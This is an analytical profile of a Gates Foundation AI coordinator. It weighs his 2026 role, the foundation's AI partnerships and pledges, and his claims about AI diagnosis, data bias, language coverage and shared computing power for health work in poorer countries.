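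Brey sounded less cautious when he told Exemplars News that the 1,334 applications had dispelled the "myth" that low- and middle-income countries were not ready for AI. The applications show that many researchers in those countries were eager to use it, but they are little evidence of whether clinics had the electricity, staff and records to put a tool to use. His own doctoral research gave reason not to treat eagerness as readiness, because the inpatient pharmacy at his hospital had asked for a Lean project and its waiting time still got longer.

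Brey and his critics agreed most on the need for evidence. He wanted to "cut through the hype", and he told Chisa that nobody should make big policy decisions based on things that "look cool and feel cool". The 2023 grants did not produce much of the evidence he wanted. In February 2026 Wellcome still saw "limited evidence about how well AI tools work in practice" when it joined the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation in a programme to evaluate AI health tools. The programme's $60 million budget was 12 times that of the 2023 grants. The same month, Devex reported Mundel's warning that if organisations introduced AI tools too quickly, the tools' errors could destroy trust.

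## What is his role in 2026, and what does he argue for?

Brey was still Deputy Director, Technology Diffusion, in 2026. J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, gives him that title in *Know the Speakers* (2026), the speaker list for a seminar in New Delhi on 17 February. Wadhwani AI (2026), an Indian non-profit that develops AI tools, listed him as "AI Task Force Lead" on the programme for another session at the same conference centre three days later.

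These are probably two names for one job, but the Wadhwani AI programme is the only source found that says he leads the task force, the internal group set up in 2023.

The Gates Foundation's staff page still listed Brey as deputy director in June 2026, and no source found gives a later title. In November, *AI for Equity*, the foundation's web page on its AI work, also gave him that title, but only in the byline of his 2023 article announcing the first grants, so it is weak evidence of his post at the end of 2026.

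The staff page is better evidence of his title than of his daily work, because parts of it appear to be old. It lists setting up an outside advisory board and guiding principles among his tasks, and both date from 2023. It also describes the first heart transplant, at Groote Schuur in December 1967, as "50 years ago", so part of the text probably dates from about 2017. According to J-PAL's newer biography, he builds practical uses for AI, shapes safeguards and coordinates efforts across the foundation to get promising tools to people in poor areas.

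### Who runs the foundation's AI work

Brey coordinates the AI work, but other senior staff run large parts of it. The Gates Foundation's *Senior Program Officer, AI and Health*, a job advertisement with a deadline of 12 August 2026, describes an "AI core team" that acts as the task force's secretariat. The team writes an AI strategy for the whole foundation, supports the strands of AI work, advises the programme teams and informs large investments. The advertisement doesn't name Brey, but a task force lead would presumably direct or work closely with this team. On this description, the programme teams still run their own AI projects.

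Between November 2025 and August 2026 the foundation advertised at least four other AI posts at Brey's rank.

| Deputy director for | Main responsibility | Base | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure for education | AI in education | Seattle | Online in November 2025 |
| AI delivery and government partnerships | AI programmes across Africa | Nairobi preferred | Deadline 19 April 2026 |
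| AI and digital health evidence | Research on which health tools work | Seattle | Online in July 2026 |
| Digital transformation and AI policy | Advice to governments, advocacy and financing | Seattle | Deadline 21 August 2026 |

The Africa post is the closest to what an outsider might expect Brey to do. According to the Gates Foundation's *Deputy Director, AI Delivery & Government Partnerships-Africa*, its holder "will lead the Foundation's AI agenda across Africa" and report to the director for Africa. The job includes adding a fourth AI hub, in Kenya, to a network of three, and introducing AI self-care tools, first in HIV programmes in South Africa and Malawi. The holder also has to train clinic staff, fit the tools into their routines and plan for weak internet connections. Brey had dealt with similar problems in his hospital projects, but by 2026 the foundation wanted someone in its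 Africa team to handle them. That January, it had announced a larger role for its African and Indian offices (Gates Foundation, 2026).

Responsibility for evidence on AI also now seems to be shared. According to the staff page, Brey oversees the development of use cases to build an evidence base for AI. The Gates Foundation's *Deputy Director, Artificial Intelligence & Digital Health Evidence and Learning* gives the holder of that post a research agenda on AI in health, including when the tools do not help. That person reports to the director of Exemplars in Global Health, a programme that studies countries with unusually good health results.

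The policy post exists partly because the work was scattered. The Gates Foundation's *Deputy Director, Digital Transformation and AI Policy & Advocacy* calls for someone to connect "fragmented efforts" across divisions, which sounds a lot like Brey's own job but is limited to policy and financing. For education, the foundation's *Deputy Director, AI Infrastructure for Education (2 Year LTE)* offered a two-year contract. Another team handled the foundation's internal use of AI, and *Senior Officer, Technical AI Initiatives 2 Year LTE* places the foundation's AI platform and the secretariat of a separate AI Steering Committee in that team.

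The advertisements show how the foundation meant to divide the work, but not whom it hired, whether the posts were new, or how the steering committee and the task force share decisions. "AI lead" is a fair description of Brey only if it means the person who coordinates the work. He does not head a single AI department, and the sources don't show that the other deputy directors answer to him.

### Partnerships, money and principles in 2026

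The programme Brey helps coordinate grew quickly in 2026. On 21 January, the foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a project to bring AI into 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa by 2028. Jerving (2026) reported in *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* that the two would commit up to $50 million in funding, technology and technical support. That is at most $50,000 a clinic, including the non-cash support. The project was to start in Rwanda, followed by Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria.

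Bill Gates described how a clinic visit might work with AI. The patient talks to an AI application beforehand, and the doctor gets a summary. The system writes a transcript of the consultation, and the patient can ask the application more questions at home. Gates distinguished this from single-purpose tools, such as an AI ultrasound that shows whether a pregnant woman needs a referral. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, hoped AI would take over some of the paperwork done by the country's more than 60,000 community health workers.

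A $200 million partnership with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, followed in May. In September the foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, 200 times the maximum budget of Brey's first grant call. It would go roughly as follows, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026):

- **Education:** 40 per cent, including AI tutoring and tools for teachers in the United States and abroad.
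- **Health care:** 40 per cent, from diagnosis and support for health workers to the discovery of drugs and vaccines.
- **Agriculture:** 10 per cent, including advice for small farmers on their own soil, weather and crops.
- **Digital foundations:** 10 per cent, including data in languages that AI tools do not yet understand.

Suzman expected the total to grow. But he also said that efficiencies from AI could not make up for the billions governments had cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

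The four headings include no separate share for safety or evaluation, though some of the health money could pay for either. Pollard (2026) observed in the Associated Press article *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* that the foundation was focusing more on spreading the benefits than on safeguards. Brey's job description covers both the fair and the safe use of AI, but most of the new money appears to be for fair use.

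The Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), published under Suzman's name, states that the data, infrastructure and markets behind AI are concentrated in a handful of wealthy countries. It is dated 23 October, but the foundation's AI page already listed an article with the same title and summary in June, so October may only be when the foundation moved the text to its rebuilt website.

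None of these accounts names Brey. He probably had some part in the larger decisions, since the task force's secretariat informs large investments, but there is no evidence that he negotiated either partnership, set the size of the pledge or wrote the principles.

### More skilled health workers

Brey's two sessions in New Delhi were close to his main interests. The first was a panel on AI in health, and the second was about small AI, meaning cheap systems that need little computing power. Both programmes list the subjects and speakers but don't record what he said, and no other public statement by him from 2025 or 2026 has turned up.

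His fullest account of his views is therefore still the undated interview with Exemplars News. He gave it after the first grants in August 2023, and he spoke of showing ChatGPT a photograph, which users couldn't do until late September that year. He also said other funders were still considering some of the unsuccessful proposals, which suggests a date no later than mid-2024. The interviewer was friendly and didn't press him very hard. Exemplars in Global Health, whose news service published the interview, was part of the foundation by 2026.

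Brey mainly argues that AI can let ordinary health workers do things that would otherwise take years of training. He imagined a nurse or general practitioner holding a phone to a patient's chest, recording the heart and getting a likely diagnosis. The health worker would then refer patients to a cardiologist if they needed one. This would save patients from waiting weeks or months for an appointment at a distant hospital. He said he was not talking about replacing the cardiologist and admitted that the technology was "not there yet".

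He also described a newly qualified doctor in rural Sudan treating a baby who is struggling to breathe. The doctor asks ChatGPT what to do, then sends it a photograph of the consulting room. ChatGPT identifies a CPAP machine, which keeps the airways open with a steady flow of air. It gives the doctor six steps for using the machine and advice on whom to contact if the baby gets worse.

The argument is strongest where there is no specialist to replace. Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, described such a case in the discussion that Jerving reported. Health workers in refugee camps in Chad were using AI to screen for tuberculosis. "There were no radiologists" to read the images, he said. The Global Fund had spent about $170 million on such screening over four years.

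The Sudanese example assumes more, because the clinic needs a working CPAP machine, electricity and an internet connection. Sands warned that many primary care clinics lack the last two. A photograph of the machine doesn't show whether it works or whether the mask fits a baby, and a wrong instruction could kill the child before a new doctor noticed the mistake. Reading a chest image for tuberculosis is a much safer place to start, because someone can confirm the result with another test.

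Referrals could lengthen cardiologists' queues, depending on what the tool's accuracy figure means. In Brey's example, the health worker tells the cardiologist that the tool has suggested a diagnosis "with 90% accuracy". If that means there is a 90 per cent chance that this patient has the condition, the referral makes sense. But if it means the tool is right for 90 per cent of all patients, most of the people referred could be free of the condition. If 10 of every 1,000 patients have it, the tool would catch nine of them but also flag 99 of the 990 who don't, so only one referral in 12 would be correct.

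Such tools therefore need to be tested in clinics to see whether they help. Ziad Obermeyer, the University of California, Berkeley researcher who opened Brey's panel in New Delhi, was working on such a test. According to J-PAL, his project evaluates an AI tool that predicts silent heart attacks in India and helps decide whom to refer.

### One word of context

Brey tried the models himself. He gave one an X-ray, which he said was not from a real case, and it correctly found fluid around the right lung. It then suggested other possible diagnoses and explained how to investigate further.

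He got a much worse result with what he called a very typical case, a patient with both tuberculosis and HIV. The model got the possible diagnoses, the tests and the treatment wrong, and he said a first-year medical student who answered like that would have failed. When he added one word to the question, his location, the model got "85% of the diagnosis" on its first try.

A cough and weight loss can have many causes, and a good doctor weighs them by how common each is locally. Tuberculosis with HIV is common in South Africa and rare in most of the places that produce medical textbooks. Without a location, the model probably answered as if the patient lived in a rich country, which would explain the change.

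Brey concluded that "we need more data", meaning data from the places where people will use the models. His test is odd evidence for that conclusion, though it may well be true. The model evidently had a good deal of information about the disease already, since a single word was enough to bring it out. For this patient, it would have been simpler to tell the model where it was being used, which a clinic app could do automatically. New local data would matter more for illnesses and treatments that the model had little information about, and Brey did not describe a test of one.

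These were also informal trials on models that are now about three years old. He did not name the models or say how he arrived at 85 per cent. He doesn't seem to have asked the question more than once, although a model can answer the same question differently each time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so his results are a poor guide to how a current model would handle the same patient. No source found reports a repeat of his test on a newer model.

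In the newer *AI for Equity*, the Gates Foundation reports that many farmers have followed advice from AI tools and seen "meaningful boosts" in yields and incomes, though it gives no figures. It is more cautious about health, saying it is still paying for research to find out where the tools are most effective. Brey went further in the interview, saying that calling AI a game changer for global health was an understatement.

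### Biased images

Brey used AI-generated images as his examples of bias. He asked a model for an image of a community health worker in Africa and got a white man wearing gloves. He said he had never seen a white male community health worker there. He then asked for the world's top decision makers on a field visit in Africa, and everyone in the image wore a dress shirt, a blue blazer and a tie.

The first picture clearly misrepresents a job that Brey knew well from the home delivery scheme in Cape Town. The second is weaker evidence, because many senior officials do dress like that. Neither picture shows whether a model would give an African patient worse medical advice, which is the more serious worry. The tuberculosis case is a better example of that problem.

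Brey blamed both kinds of mistake on training data that mostly represents rich countries. He said models would be less relevant in poorer countries until developers fixed this. He thought developers should watch for bias while building the technology, but he didn't think it was a reason to slow down. This approach is easier to accept for a tool that drafts a radio message than for one that recommends a treatment, because bias can harm a patient before anyone notices it.

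This rested on an argument Brey had already made about tuberculosis, that companies neglect people who cannot pay. He feared that the benefits of AI would "trickle down over many, many years", and he wanted the foundation to pay researchers in low- and middle-income countries to show what the technology could do there. Gates made much the same argument for the $1 billion pledge in 2026, writing that the market alone would build the best tools first for those most able to pay.

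### Languages and voice

Brey called language one of the biggest barriers to access. He said there were 2,000 languages in the world and that AI models covered very few of them. The usual estimate is about 7,000, which makes his point stronger. He may have been thinking of Africa, where roughly 2,000 languages are spoken.

He added that translating text would not be enough. Many of the people he wanted to reach struggle to read and write, so they would need to speak to the tools and hear the answers. This makes the task harder because developers need recordings of many speakers as well as written text, and some languages have little of either.

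In September 2026 the foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve AI in neglected languages. Pollard (2026), in *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI*, reported that the coalition hoped to reach more than 3 billion people within five years. Suzman said the work would be worth doing "even if AI was frozen right now", because people could use the new data with existing tools. This is the clearest match between Brey's views and the foundation's later spending, though there is no evidence in the sources that the coalition was his idea.

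### A "GAVI for compute"

Brey's most specific proposal was about computing power. He said researchers in poorer countries had come to the foundation "pleading for access". Sellers told them there was a long queue, and many researchers could not even rent computers over the internet because they had no suitable credit card, could not easily get foreign currency, or lived in countries that did not interest some providers. He compared this to the COVID-19 vaccines, which went first to those who could pay most.

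His answer was a "GAVI for compute". Gavi, the vaccine alliance, combines donors' money with the demand of many poor countries to buy vaccines in bulk at lower prices. Brey wanted a similar arrangement to lower the price of computing power and share it more equally. He described it as something the foundation was thinking about, and did not say who would pay, how much computing power it would buy or who would get it.

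The idea is partly practical. A single large buyer could pay the providers in dollars and pass the computing time on to universities, sparing them the trouble with credit cards and currencies. It could probably also get a discount that one laboratory could not.

Scarcity is harder to solve through joint buying, as his own comparison with Gavi shows. Gavi helped to run COVAX, which bought COVID-19 vaccines jointly for poorer countries, but COVAX had to wait while rich countries took most of the early supply. Joint buying lowers prices best when producers can make more of a product. When chips are short, the alliance would have to outbid technology companies that spend far more than any charity. Computing power is also a continuing cost, whereas a child needs only a few doses of most vaccines.

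No source found shows that the foundation set up such a scheme. In its 2026 partnerships, AI companies contribute their technology directly instead, as OpenAI does in Horizon1000. Gates told the audience at Davos that the foundation would probably rate AI companies on their generosity at some point, as a group it funds already does for drug companies. Donated technology can reach clinics sooner than a new purchasing alliance could, but the company decides what to give and for how long. The small systems on the agenda at Brey's second session in New Delhi would reduce the problem in another way, because a clinic that can run a tool on a cheap device needs much less outside computing power.
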